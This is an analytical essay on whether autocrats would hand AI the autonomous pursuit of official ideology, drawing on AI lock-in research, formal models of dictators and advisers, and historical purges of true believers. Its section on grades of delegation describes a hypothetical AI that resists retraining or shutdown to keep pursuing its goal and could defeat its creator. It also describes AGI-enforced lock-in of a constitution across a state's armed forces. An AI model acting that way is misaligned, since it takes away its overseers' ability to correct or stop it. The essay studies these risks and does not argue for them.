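# Whether autocrats would delegate the autonomous pursuit of official ideology to AI

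## What a ruler would be handing over

An autocrat who governs with the help of advanced AI could have a system that obeys him or one that serves his regime's official doctrine. The two would behave in much the same way while he upholds the doctrine, but differently once he changes his mind. Suppose a regime teaches that private trade is exploitation, and its ruler, short of money, decides to court foreign investors. The obedient system would rewrite the schoolbooks when he tells it to, while the system that serves the doctrine would keep the old ones and work against his order.

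Some writers on the long-term future fear that a regime could build its ideology into AI powerful enough to run and defend a state, and that the ideology would then outlast everyone who chose it. Whether a ruler would want to build such AI is a question about power, separate from the technical question of whether anyone could. History offers a good deal of evidence about what rulers would want, because dictators have always had to work through ministers, generals and secret policemen who might one day stop obeying.

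### Rulers and their doctrines

An autocrat is a ruler or small ruling group that free elections cannot remove. To count cases, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, code a government as autocratic if its leader took power by means other than reasonably fair and competitive elections, if an elected government later changed the rules to limit competition (by arresting opposition politicians, say), or if the army bars popular parties from standing or dictates important policies. They find 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

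Two of their regime types matter most for delegation. In a personalist regime, one man, whether or not he is a military officer, has discretion over policy and appointments. In a party regime (which they call "dominant-party"), a ruling party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services, and it can sometimes constrain the leader. A personalist ruler who gave an AI the authority to enforce doctrine would be limiting his own discretion, while a party's leadership might see some use in limiting its leader's discretion this way.

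The consequences of losing command also differ. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death immediately after leaving office, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party regimes. A personalist ruler therefore has more to fear from any agent he cannot stop.

The official ideology is the doctrine a regime publicly gives as the purpose and justification of its rule. Regimes vary widely in how much it matters in practice. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* follows the political scientist Juan Linz in distinguishing authoritarian governments, which concentrate power but leave people some private life, from totalitarian ones, which add complete ideological control and mass mobilisation. Most authoritarian regimes never become totalitarian, and a ruler who uses the official ideology mainly for ceremony has little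 reason to want an AI that would pursue it in earnest.

Doctrines also differ in how easily they can be used against the ruler. Rudolf Hess summed up the Nazi leader principle as "the Führer is always right". An AI built to serve that principle would have followed Hitler through every reversal, so until he died it would have been indistinguishable from one built to obey him. A doctrine with a founding text, such as Marx's *Capital* or a holy book, is easier to use against a ruler, because a sufficiently literal reader can cite the text to show that he has departed from it.

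### Four grades of delegation

Delegating means giving an agent the right to make decisions, which is more than having it carry them out. A ruler could go as far as letting an AI run a ministry of education.

At the lowest grade, execution, the AI does only what the ruler orders. It drafts the schoolbooks, assigns teachers and marks exams, while the ruler, or a minister who answers to him, decides what the books contain. If he comes to favor foreign investment, the next print run changes to match. Strictly speaking, this isn't delegation, however capable the system is.

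With revocable discretion, the AI sets the syllabus, picks head teachers and decides which historians are acceptable, all without asking, using the official ideology as its guide. The ruler can still overrule it, retrain it or switch it off, and it accepts this. But a delegation is revocable only if the ruler can withdraw it in practice as well as on paper. A ruler who has dismissed every official who knew how to run the schools may no longer be able to take control of them back from the AI.

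A system at either of these grades is an obedient tool. It does what the ruler currently orders and accepts correction or shutdown.

Trusteeship doesn't reduce the ruler's own power, at least formally. The AI obeys him for as long as he lives, and he can amend its instructions until the day he dies. It then gains authority over the schools and keeps the syllabus true to the doctrine, so his successor cannot change what they teach, whatever his views on private trade.

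At the highest grade, autonomy, the AI has the doctrine as its own goal from the start. It enforces the old syllabus even against the living ruler, and it resists being retrained or shut down because either would stop it from pursuing that goal. Such a system is an autonomous ideological agent, and it could defeat the ruler who created it.

*Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* makes a similar distinction for AI in general, between systems that obey and systems that have their own values and refuse orders that conflict with them. A comment on the essay adds that if the makers later decide those values were poor and find that they cannot change them, the AI has locked the values in.

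### Which grades would fix the doctrine

Goal lock-in means that someone has fixed a goal so firmly that later people are very unlikely to change it. Writers define lock-in differently. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it by uncertainty. Lock-in happens at a given moment if the long-run outcome was open before it and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, which in the paper means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.)

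They prefer this to an older definition, on which lock-in makes change almost impossible, because "impossible" raises the awkward question of who has which options. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives another reason for the same preference, which is that in some of the central cases the people in power could change their society at any time but never do.

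Autonomy would fix the doctrine from the day the ruler switched the system on, and trusteeship from the day he died. Under execution or revocable discretion, he could still change it. He might keep it the same for fifty years if he is the kind of ruler *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes, so certain of his own righteousness that he resists all further reflection. But the doctrine would last only as long as he, and later his successor, chose to keep it.

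Obedient tools can entrench a ruler without entrenching the official doctrine. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup, or stood by while others did, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems in those posts would prevent this if they were aligned with the regime. They also describe institutions that are "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions", meaning the decisions of whoever holds control. A ruler in that position could stay in office for life and still drop the doctrine at any time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, lists distributions of power, values and institutional arrangements as separate things that might become effectively permanent.

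None of this means that an obedient AI is harmless. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* holds that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully does what a fanatical human intends. The four grades are consistent with that claim, since they sort systems by what would survive the ruler's change of mind, not by how much harm they could do.

A ministry of education is also too weak to lock in anything alone, because soldiers could cut the power if its AI refused the ruler. MacAskill describes what a dominant state would need to do to make a constitution permanent. It would align an AGI so that enforcing the constitution is the AGI's own goal, then give it the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country outright or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the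 original to check that the working systems had kept to their goals. Locking in an official ideology this way would mean giving AI autonomy across the whole state, including the armed forces. A ruler who wanted to stop himself from later changing his doctrine would therefore have to give up control of the army as well as the schools.

### The claim in *AGI and Lock-in*

All of this assumes that people can align an AI with a goal, meaning that they can make it pursue the goal competently and fail only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems, whether the goal is to obey the ruler or to serve the doctrine.

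Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem, and they ask what would follow once AGI exists.

The first concerns memory. A written doctrine leaves later readers to argue over cases the founders never considered. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, for example. An AI could instead study the doctrine at length, question the founders about edge cases, and keep giving mostly unambiguous judgements after they were gone. Digital error correction and copies in many locations would keep the AI intact through anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. The paper's examples of goals for such a system include democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, and doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

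The second part, faithful execution, is harder. An AI that runs schools has to learn as it goes, and learning might shift its goals. The paper's remedy is to keep returning to the original version. If a chapter were disputed, the ministry's AI would start up a fresh copy from the founding year, or several copies with different briefings, to see whether they agreed. Other copies would supervise the longest-running systems and reset them when they strayed. A regime that feared drift enough could forbid any line of thought that tended to cause it, so even an incoherent doctrine might survive if it went unexamined.

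If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The paper treats its arguments about memory and defence as solid, and those about alignment and drift as somewhat less certain, because it cannot show that it has excluded every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, it concludes that it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and it considers the arguments for a probability of at least 20 percent fairly robust.

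They expect alignment to be easier for a would-be founder of such an institution partly because they assume a dominant power could ban rival AI and then use slow and wasteful methods to check its own. An ordinary autocrat, who rules one country among several, can't ban rival AI abroad and so can't rely on such methods. MacAskill thinks a single country could still lock in a constitution at home, but that it would be permanent only if the country became the global hegemon or kept a stable share of world power.

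The paper repeatedly states that its claim is about feasibility. On motive, it concedes that perhaps almost no one would build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change. In the terms used above, perhaps almost no ruler would choose autonomy. If that is right, the technical argument still stands, but much of the danger that an ideology will escape its founders' control goes away. The concession does not cover trusteeship, because a trustee's maker can keep changing the goal for as long as he lives.

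Finnveden and colleagues do give reasons why some people would seek stability. Some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. A society with AGI might be so rich that stability would cost little by comparison, and a dominant power could buy it in instalments, a few decades at first and more later, without settling at the outset exactly what to preserve. Technology might also change so fast that leaders would need unusual stability just to stay in power, or stay alive, for their natural lifespans. (The paper adds that rival groups might use AI to enforce a compromise, and that AI systems need not age or die.)

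The point about lifespans is probably the strongest of these as a prediction about rulers, because it assumes only that they are self-interested. It also gives the least reason to expect that they would build AI to serve the doctrine. A ruler who wants to survive a turbulent few decades would want obedient guards, and has no obvious reason to acquire ones that would turn on him over a point of theory.

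### Two predictions

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to exert extensive control over the future once it becomes possible, because attempts to hold on to power or entrench an ideology are so common in history. His examples run from the crusade that wiped out the Cathars in southern France to the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. He also gives a reason that should appeal to sincere ideologues. Leaving what one values unprotected can look reckless, and a fascist would hardly want to risk his regime falling to communism or liberal democracy. He allows that even a world dictator might later cede power or think his values over at length. His historical examples are less decisive than they look, though, because most of them mix power with ideology, as when Stalin's Terror purged the Communist Party itself.

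The forum post *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that even if researchers learned how to give an AI good values of its own, no one would use the method. The people in charge of such projects like power, and those who like it too little soon lose it to someone who likes it more. They would want an AI that follows their instructions, and they could justify that choice by citing the strong case that such an AI is also safer. The post is concerned with giving an AI some questionable aggregate of everyone's values. But a ruler may care about his own ideology nearly as much as he cares about ruling, and the argument needs to hold in that case too.

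Under both predictions, rulers would use AI to secure themselves. The predictions differ on whether any ruler would also give up the power to order new schoolbooks.

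## Why rulers fear able subordinates

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people inside their own government. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders, excluding interim ones, who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

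Svolik counts anyone from the ruler's inner circle, the government, or the army and police as an insider, so a coup in his sense need not involve soldiers. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. The pattern holds when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, since they may have fallen because they were new to the job.

These figures describe how rulers fall, not how likely any given ruler is to face a coup. They leave out rulers who died a natural death in office or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, as well as those whose precautions worked. Svolik separates contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to replace them, from established ones, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and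 Stalin died of a stroke. None of them fell to his inner circle, but that doesn't show that they worried about it too much.

Svolik argues that the danger arises because dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements between a ruler and his allies, and because violence is always available to settle a dispute. If a president promises a general that he will keep his command, the general can rely on the promise only as far as he could punish the president for breaking it. Regular committees with formal rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, ease the problem by letting each side see more of what the other is doing. That may be one reason party regimes can tolerate capable people near the top.

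So a ruler has good reason to fear the people who work for him. Whether he should fear the able ones more is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly with formal models.

### The ruler, the vizier and the enemy

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first of these models in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In it, a dictator does not know how strong his enemy is. His vizier, or chief adviser, is better at judging whether the enemy would win, and the enemy can offer the vizier a bribe to change sides. Egorov and Sonin concluded that dictators, especially weak ones, give up ability in their subordinates to get loyalty. This loyalty-competence trade-off exists because a subordinate's ability can itself make him more dangerous to the ruler.

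*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) generalizes the earlier account of ruler and adviser. In the 2011 model, the vizier was fully informed whenever the dictator was safe, while in the 2026 model the adviser can mistake safety for danger as well as danger for safety. The reasoning is otherwise much the same.

The ruler first chooses an adviser, knowing how able each candidate is. Ability here means only how accurately the adviser can judge whether the ruler is in danger. The worst candidate is right half the time, and the best is always right. The ruler then turns out to be either vulnerable or safe, and the adviser forms his judgement. The adviser also learns how well the opposition would treat him if it took over, which the ruler cannot observe. He reports to the ruler, honestly or not, and the ruler either takes a costly precaution or carries on as usual. The ruler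 falls only if he was vulnerable and took no precaution.

Treason in this model is therefore a lie. The adviser sees that the ruler is in danger and tells him that all is well. (An adviser who believes the ruler is safe has no reason to lie, since a false alarm would gain him nothing.)

The adviser's choice depends on a wage, a reward and a punishment. If he reports the danger, the ruler takes the precaution and survives, and the adviser collects his wage, w. If he hides the danger and has judged it correctly, the ruler falls and the new ruler gives him a reward, R. If he has misjudged it, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment, π. Because only a surviving ruler can punish him, the threat of punishment deters the adviser only to the extent that he thinks the ruler might survive.

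Write P for the adviser's estimate, once he has seen signs of danger, that the danger is real. He lies if

P × R − (1 − P) × π > w,

which rearranges to

R > w + ((1 − P) / P) × (w + π).

The right-hand side is the smallest bribe that will persuade the adviser to betray the ruler. A more accurate adviser has a higher P when he sees signs of danger, so a smaller bribe is enough.

Knowing a plot's chances can greatly reduce the bribe a subordinate needs to join it. In an invented example, a vizier earns 1 by staying loyal and loses 10 if he joins a plot that fails. The bribe is paid only if the plot succeeds. If he thinks the plot has an even chance, he needs a bribe of 12 to match his wage, because half of 12 minus half of 10 is 1. If he knows the chance is nine in ten, he needs only about 2.2, less than a fifth as much.

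Harsher punishment does little to fix this. If the ruler raises the penalty from 10 to 100, the price of a vizier who thinks the plot has an even chance of success rises from 12 to 102, while the price of one who sees nine chances in ten rises from 2.2 to about 12. A vizier who is certain that the plot will succeed can be bought for anything above his wage, whatever the penalty.

A vizier will also lie for a smaller payment when his ruler is more likely to be vulnerable. A vizier whose judgement is right 90 percent of the time needs about 5.9 to risk a lie if his ruler is vulnerable only one time in five, because signs of danger are then quite often false alarms. He needs about 1.3 if his ruler is vulnerable four times in five.

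The adviser in this model only reports to the ruler, who makes every decision. Egorov and Sonin nevertheless point out that relying on somebody's private information amounts to sharing power with him, because he gains some real authority even if the ruler keeps all the formal authority. A ruler can therefore lose power to an adviser even if he never formally delegates any.

### Why an insecure ruler picks mediocre men

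Able advisers are better at noticing threats to a ruler, but they are also better at betraying him. He can lose power because an able adviser lied or because an incompetent one made an honest mistake, so he has to weigh the two risks when choosing whom to appoint.

The table below extends the invented example, keeping the wage at 1 and the penalty at 10. It assumes the ruler is vulnerable half the time and the opposition's offers average 4, with small offers more common than large ones (an exponential distribution).

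| How often the adviser judges correctly | Smallest bribe that turns him | Chance that he hides a danger he has seen | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance that the ruler pays for precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 5% | 26% | 48% |
| 70% | 5.7 | 24% | 23% | 38% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 57% | 31% | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 78% | 39% | 11% |

Of these four advisers, the one who is right 70 percent of the time leaves the ruler least likely to fall. The adviser who is always right is the most dangerous, because he hides nearly four in five of the threats he sees. He does save the ruler money on precautions, partly because he raises fewer false alarms and partly because he leaves many real threats unreported.

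The ruler's choice then depends on how much he minds losing office compared with taking precautions. Egorov and Sonin prove that he picks a less able adviser when he has more to lose, and a more able one when precautions are more burdensome. With the numbers in the table, the effect is modest. He would want an adviser who is right between about 77 and 82 percent of the time, nearer 77 if he has a lot to lose. If he had even more to lose, he would take the precaution every time and wouldn't need an adviser. Egorov and Sonin study only the cases in which an adviser is worth hiring.

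The model therefore implies that personalist dictators would tolerate less ability in their subordinates than leaders of party regimes would, because personalist dictators tend to fare worse after losing power.

Egorov and Sonin assume that an adviser's sympathy for the opposition is unrelated to his ability. They note that the trade-off would be worse if abler advisers were also more sympathetic to the opposition.

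A ruler can ease the trade-off by appointing a council. In Egorov and Sonin's model with two advisers, who judge the danger independently, each potential traitor has to worry about what the other will report, so each demands a larger bribe. The ruler can then risk appointing abler people. He also gets better information by combining two judgements. As in their main result, though, a ruler with more to lose still picks less able advisers. They also cite a 2015 paper by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general he can find and keeps him in line by underfunding him. This sacrifices some of the army's strength instead of the general's competence.

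### Repression and bad advice

How much a ruler has to lose depends partly on what he has done. In the 2026 paper, Egorov and Sonin model a game that continues indefinitely. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser.

Executing a rival makes a challenge in the next round less likely. A rival left alive will challenge the ruler again, whereas after an execution a new challenger appears only with some probability. But execution also gives the ruler a permanent reputation for killing rivals. Anyone who later overthrows him has reason to kill him, because he would probably execute rivals again if he regained power. Since losing office now means death, the ruler picks a less able adviser, whose worse advice makes a fatal mistake more likely.

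Executing one rival also makes a ruler more likely to execute others. He no longer has a reputation to protect, so in the model he executes every newcomer he defeats.

There is always an equilibrium (a pattern from which no player gains by departing alone) in which every winner executes every loser. A ruler who expects to be killed whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy. Sometimes there is also a merciful equilibrium, in which rulers spare their rivals and expect to be spared. It exists over a wider range of conditions when execution is worse for the victim and when killing rivals does less to prevent new challenges. Advisers are at least as able under the merciful equilibrium as under any other. In all the other equilibria, more effective repression leads the ruler to appoint less able people, presumably because facing fewer challenges makes power more valuable and so more painful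 to lose.

Some countries have had merciful politics of this kind. Egorov and Sonin count that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once, and General de Santa Anna came back at least five times. After 1945, Władysław Gomułka in Poland, János Kádár in Hungary and Deng Xiaoping in China fell from favour and later returned to lead their countries.

Their main example of the repressive path is Vladimir Putin. They report that he has relied increasingly on old personal connections, gave as many as seven of his former bodyguards high government posts, and, before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support the war. They also cite Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. They think the advisers around each man failed to warn him of a likely disaster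 because he had chosen them for other qualities, not because they were traitors. Distrust can therefore harm a ruler even in decisions where nobody had a chance to betray him.

Francisco Franco looks like a counterexample, since he brought in competent economic reformers in 1957–59, about two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression in Spain had fallen drastically by then, so the theory would have predicted better appointments. The reply is fair, but a theory that accounts for both Putin and Franco needs an independent measure of how much each man feared losing power.

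### Prospects under the next ruler

Able subordinates could be dangerous even if their ability gave them no special knowledge of plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who carries out an ordinary task, such as running economic policy, and chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chances of survival. The next ruler will also need somebody to run economic policy, so a competent minister can expect to keep his job or find another. He would lose little if the ruler fell, and so has less reason to try to prevent it than an incompetent minister, who has nowhere else to go.

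A finance minister who expects to do well under any ruler may be slow to take risks for the current one, even if he never conspires against him. This account also helps explain why Putin made his bodyguards high officials, since few other presidents would have done so. It also suggests that a ruler can have both loyalty and ability by ruining an able man's prospects under anyone else, for instance by involving him in crimes that no successor would forgive.

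In Egorov and Sonin's model, the enemy comes from outside the ruler's circle and the vizier only helps him. In Svolik's count, however, insiders removed the rulers themselves. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, makes this threat central to its model by letting the agent seize power and become the dictator. An earlier version, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025), starts from a gap in the economics of organisations. Economists have studied how a supervisor can get effort out of a subordinate when no court will enforce their agreement, but they have always taken for granted which of the two is the supervisor, and in a dictatorship that can change suddenly.

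While the paper was still in progress, Gehlbach explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* how its model differs from Egorov and Sonin's. In the paper's model, the ruler can choose to have no vizier, and the threat comes from the vizier himself. The game also continues after a coup, so a vizier who takes over must decide whether to hire one of his own.

Gehlbach describes three kinds of regime that follow from the analysis and names each after a historical case. In the first, which he calls the Idi Amin Principle, the ruler has no stable right-hand man. Amin ruled Uganda for eight years without one and often served as his own minister of defence. This tends to happen when a ruler is so incompetent that he doubts he could win a fight for power, because he would have to give a vizier more to keep him content than the vizier's help is worth. It also happens when power is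 very lucrative, since any vizier would then be tempted to take it.

Most autocrats do recruit subordinates, but they generally avoid both the most and the least able candidates. Gehlbach's example of this pattern, the Molotov Principle, is Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, whom Trotsky called "mediocrity personified". Gehlbach thinks that description is unfair, but agrees that Molotov was less able than Trotsky.

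The third is the Atatürk Principle, that more capable rulers are willing to recruit more capable agents. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Atatürk could do this because he was so capable himself, and he was lucky that such a man was available. Gehlbach regards partnerships like this as exceptions.

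Both approaches treat able subordinates as dangerous to a ruler, but they differ on which rulers are most at risk. Egorov and Sonin focus on how much the ruler has to lose and leave his own ability out of their model. For Gehlbach and his co-authors, both his ability and the spoils of office matter a great deal. An able ruler who gained little wealth from office could be fairly relaxed about an able deputy, while a mediocre ruler with a large oil income would have reason to trust nobody.

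### How much of this is anecdote

A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions without showing that those assumptions hold for actual courts and cabinets. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the 2011 paper's two authors told general readers that it contained a "toy model", comparable to the simplified atom in a high school physics course. He wrote that such models give a rough idea of how something works but are often no use for precise estimates or forecasts. The same caution applies to the numbers in the table above.

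Some systematic evidence supports the trade-off. Egorov and Sonin cite five studies, published between 2015 and 2024, that they say confirm it in different settings, including one by Bai and Zhou on Mao's Cultural Revolution. Research on African cabinets offers less direct support. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) estimates how a minister's risk of dismissal changes with time in office in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. The risk rises at first, then drops once the minister is fully entrenched. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi argue that leaders' worries about survival explain much of why so many of these governments lacked competence. They infer this from when ministers lose their jobs, but leaders who rotate posts to reward supporters might produce a similar pattern.

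The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other until a regime degenerates. In *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) describe as anecdotal both the evidence on how Putin came to invade Ukraine and the evidence that dictatorships become repressive and incompetent together in their later years. The invasion cannot test the theory, because they first circulated it fourteen months after the war began. They do cite statistical work by Besley and Kudamatsu on bad policy late in a ruler's tenure, and by Jones and Olken, who used leaders' unexpected deaths to show that individual leaders do the most harm where nothing constrains them. Both findings fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler view that a long-serving ruler has fewer people able to stop his mistakes. Egorov and Sonin treat that view as a complement to their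 own.

It seems safe to say that many rulers have passed over able people out of fear, and that they often had reason to. It is much less certain how much ability they typically give up by doing this, or whether they give up more as they become more repressive.

### Ambition and information

The models combine assumptions about what the subordinate wants with assumptions about what he knows.

On ambition, the models assume that the subordinate cares about his own wage, reward and punishment, and that somebody other than the ruler can offer him something he values. This is the opposition's reward in Egorov and Sonin's model, a career under the next ruler in Zakharov's, and the ruler's own position in the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors. The reward need not be money or office, since a subordinate devoted to the official ideology might betray the ruler for the sake of that ideology.

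The assumptions about information come mainly from Egorov and Sonin. The adviser knows more than the ruler about whether the ruler is in danger, and an abler adviser knows this more accurately. The ruler can't check the adviser's report before acting on it, and he can't see how much the opposition would pay the adviser. Whether the report was true becomes known only after the struggle, when the winner can reward or punish the adviser for it.

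In their model, removing the adviser's ambition removes the trade-off. Some people hope an obedient machine would be an adviser whom no reward could tempt. Such an adviser would never hide a danger he had seen, so the ruler would fall only through honest mistakes. With the numbers in the table, the ruler's chance of falling would be 15 percent if the adviser were right 70 percent of the time, 5 percent if he were right 90 percent of the time, and zero if he were always right. The ruler would therefore want the ablest adviser he could get, though he would still be acting on reports he could not check.

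## Why rulers turn on true believers

Rulers have often jailed or killed the people who took their doctrine most seriously, even though such people might seem well suited to running the schools and the police with little supervision. A true believer serves the official ideology for its own sake, so he works for it when nobody is watching, and a rival would find it harder to win him over with a better salary than to win over most people. An autonomous ideological agent would be a believer too, so a ruler deciding whether to build one would have the same reasons for caution.

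### The ally principle

In theories of delegation, the ally principle is the idea that a ruler should prefer agents who share his goals. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) defines it as the finding that a principal (whoever delegates authority) picks the agent ideologically closest to him.

The usual models place policies on a line. Suppose a ruler wants to confiscate 50 percent of the country's large estates but doesn't know local conditions, so if he writes the decree himself, the share seized will be either 30 or 70 percent. An official who knows the countryside can achieve any share he chooses. The ruler gains by delegating to any official whose preferred share is between 30 and 70 percent, and gains most if that official also wants 50.

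By Jo's account, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, derived the principle for agents who are fully informed and equally capable, and found that it can fail when they are not. Jo adds that it can fail even for well-informed agents, because a minister has to work through a staff. Say the officials in the land ministry want to seize only 20 percent, and overruling them is so much trouble that the minister does it only when their choice is more than 20 points from his own. If he agrees with the ruler on 50, the officials will choose 30, and he will let it stand. If he wants 70, they will have to go up to 50, which is exactly what the ruler wanted. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Jo's.)

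The ruler therefore does better to appoint someone more radical than himself. But once the minister has replaced the old officials with people who think as he does, the ministry will seize 70 percent. Jo was writing about American government agencies, but the model may also explain why an autocrat facing a reluctant bureaucracy might recruit zealots, and when he might regret it.

Evidence for the principle itself is mixed. Jo reviews studies of whether American legislators delegate more when their own party controls the executive. One supports the principle, another is hard to interpret, and a third finds no relationship.

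### A ruler with two goals

In these models, the ruler cares only about policy. Real autocrats also want to stay in power, most of them above all else. To do so, a ruler may eventually need a loan from capitalists or a truce with infidels. A believer who agrees with him completely about doctrine may still disagree about whether keeping him in office is worth the compromise.

A believer is safer than a careerist while the ruler keeps to the doctrine, but much more dangerous once the ruler abandons it. The vizier in the earlier example wanted a bribe of 12 to join a plot with an even chance of success. Suppose he is a believer, and living under a government that upholds the doctrine is worth 10 to him. If the ruler upholds it and the plotters would not, the vizier's price rises to 22. If the ruler has dropped it and the plotters promise to restore it, his price falls to 2.

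Plotters have to pay for each officer they bribe, but promising to restore the doctrine costs no more for a thousand officers than for one. The doctrine also helps believers act together. Officers who resent a ruler for private reasons have to sound each other out, at great risk. If he openly breaks a rule found in every schoolbook, each believer knows the others have noticed.

### Warriors, stormtroopers and Red Guards

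Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, owed much of his kingdom to the Ikhwan, tribal warriors committed to the strict Wahhabi form of Islam. By 1926 they had helped him conquer the Hejaz, which contains Mecca and Medina. In *Britain, Her Middle East Mandates and the Emergence of Saudi-Arabia, 1926-1932*, Hagar (1981) used British archives to reconstruct how the alliance later broke down.

The Ikhwan wanted to keep fighting the infidels, which now meant raiding Iraq and Transjordan, both under British control. They thought telephones and cars were the devil's magic. They also resented Ibn Saud for making treaties with unbelievers and for letting Muslims they considered infidels come on pilgrimage. Ibn Saud believed that Britain held the balance of power in the region. In May 1927 he had signed a treaty in which the British recognised his independence as "complete and absolute", and he could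 have lost his kingdom in a war over Iraq.

That November the Ikhwan attacked an Iraqi police post at the wells of Busaiyah, near the frontier. Ibn Saud had himself protested that the post broke an earlier agreement. Hagar points out that Ibn Saud shared the Ikhwan's view of the frontier posts but was prepared to negotiate about them.

Ibn Saud spent more than a year trying to avoid a break. In December 1928 he assembled the tribal leaders at Riyadh and offered to abdicate, but the religious scholars said they would accept no other ruler. Even the leaders who stayed loyal asked him whether his religion allowed him to accept such frontiers. When the raids continued, he took an army to meet the rebels in March 1929, reached a temporary agreement with their leader, Faisal al-Dowaish, and attacked the next day. Hagar considers this battle, al-Siblah, indecisive. Ibn Saud then asked the British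 for arms and hoped they would keep the rebels from taking refuge in neighbouring countries. The rebellion ended in January 1930.

The Ikhwan leaders had motives besides faith. According to Hagar, three of them had agreed to divide the kingdom among themselves if they won. Doctrine probably mattered more to their followers and to the loyal tribes who might have joined them.

Hitler's stormtroopers, the SA, had fought his street battles before he became chancellor in 1933. A year later they had around three million members, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. Their leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted the SA to become the core of a new army. Many of his men also expected a second revolution, against big business and the old elite. They could cite the party's 1920 programme, which promised to nationalise trusts and which the party had declared unalterable, so the leader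 principle had not entirely freed Hitler from the party's written promises.

Hitler needed the generals because only they could rebuild the army quickly, and because he wanted their consent to take over the powers of the dying President Hindenburg. Over three days beginning on 30 June 1934, the SS, then a smaller force within the SA, murdered at least 85 people, including Röhm. Historians have found no good evidence that Röhm was planning a coup. He was dangerous because he led a huge organisation whose demands Hitler could no longer meet without risking the generals' support.

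Mao's behavior fits Jo's model. Communist Party officials were obstructing him, and he feared that his successors would abandon the revolution, so in 1966 he encouraged students who were far more radical than the officials to rebel against them. The students, who called themselves Red Guards, wanted to destroy every trace of the old society and drive out officials who had taken the "capitalist road". By the end of the year they had helped him defeat his opponents in the party leadership.

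Some of the rebels then took the doctrine further than Mao wanted. The party's programme for the Cultural Revolution had praised the elections of the Paris Commune of 1871, which Marx admired, and in February 1967 radicals in Shanghai proclaimed a commune of their own. Mao asked what would become of the party if every city did the same, and within weeks they renamed it a revolutionary committee. In January 1968 Yang Xiguang, a nineteen-year-old in Hunan, wrote an essay arguing that a new class of "red capitalists" ruled China and that only real communes could overthrow it, and he then spent ten years in prison.

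By then rival Red Guard factions were fighting each other with stolen weapons, and Mao needed order. In July 1968 he sent thousands of workers to occupy Tsinghua University in Beijing, where students killed several of them. He summoned the student leaders and told them he had sent the workers himself. That December he called for educated young people to learn from the peasants, and over the next decade the government moved some 16 million of them to the countryside.

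### Believers without weapons

Rulers have also moved against believers who commanded no troops. In July 2018 Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, dismissed workers who were trying to set up a union branch, and police detained them and some of their supporters. Students from Peking University and elsewhere, many of them members of campus Marxist societies, travelled south to help get the workers released and reinstated. One of the students, Yue Xin, appealed to Xi Jinping in an open letter. Three months earlier Xi had marked Marx's 200th birthday by urging party members to study his works.

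The students had taken him at his word, but the party wanted no labour unrest and no unions outside its own federation. In August police raided the flat where the students were staying and detained about fifty people. That December police detained the head of Peking University's Marxist Society on his way to celebrate Mao's birthday. The students could not have overthrown anyone, but they had begun to organise across universities and factories, and the state could not easily denounce them for reading Marx.

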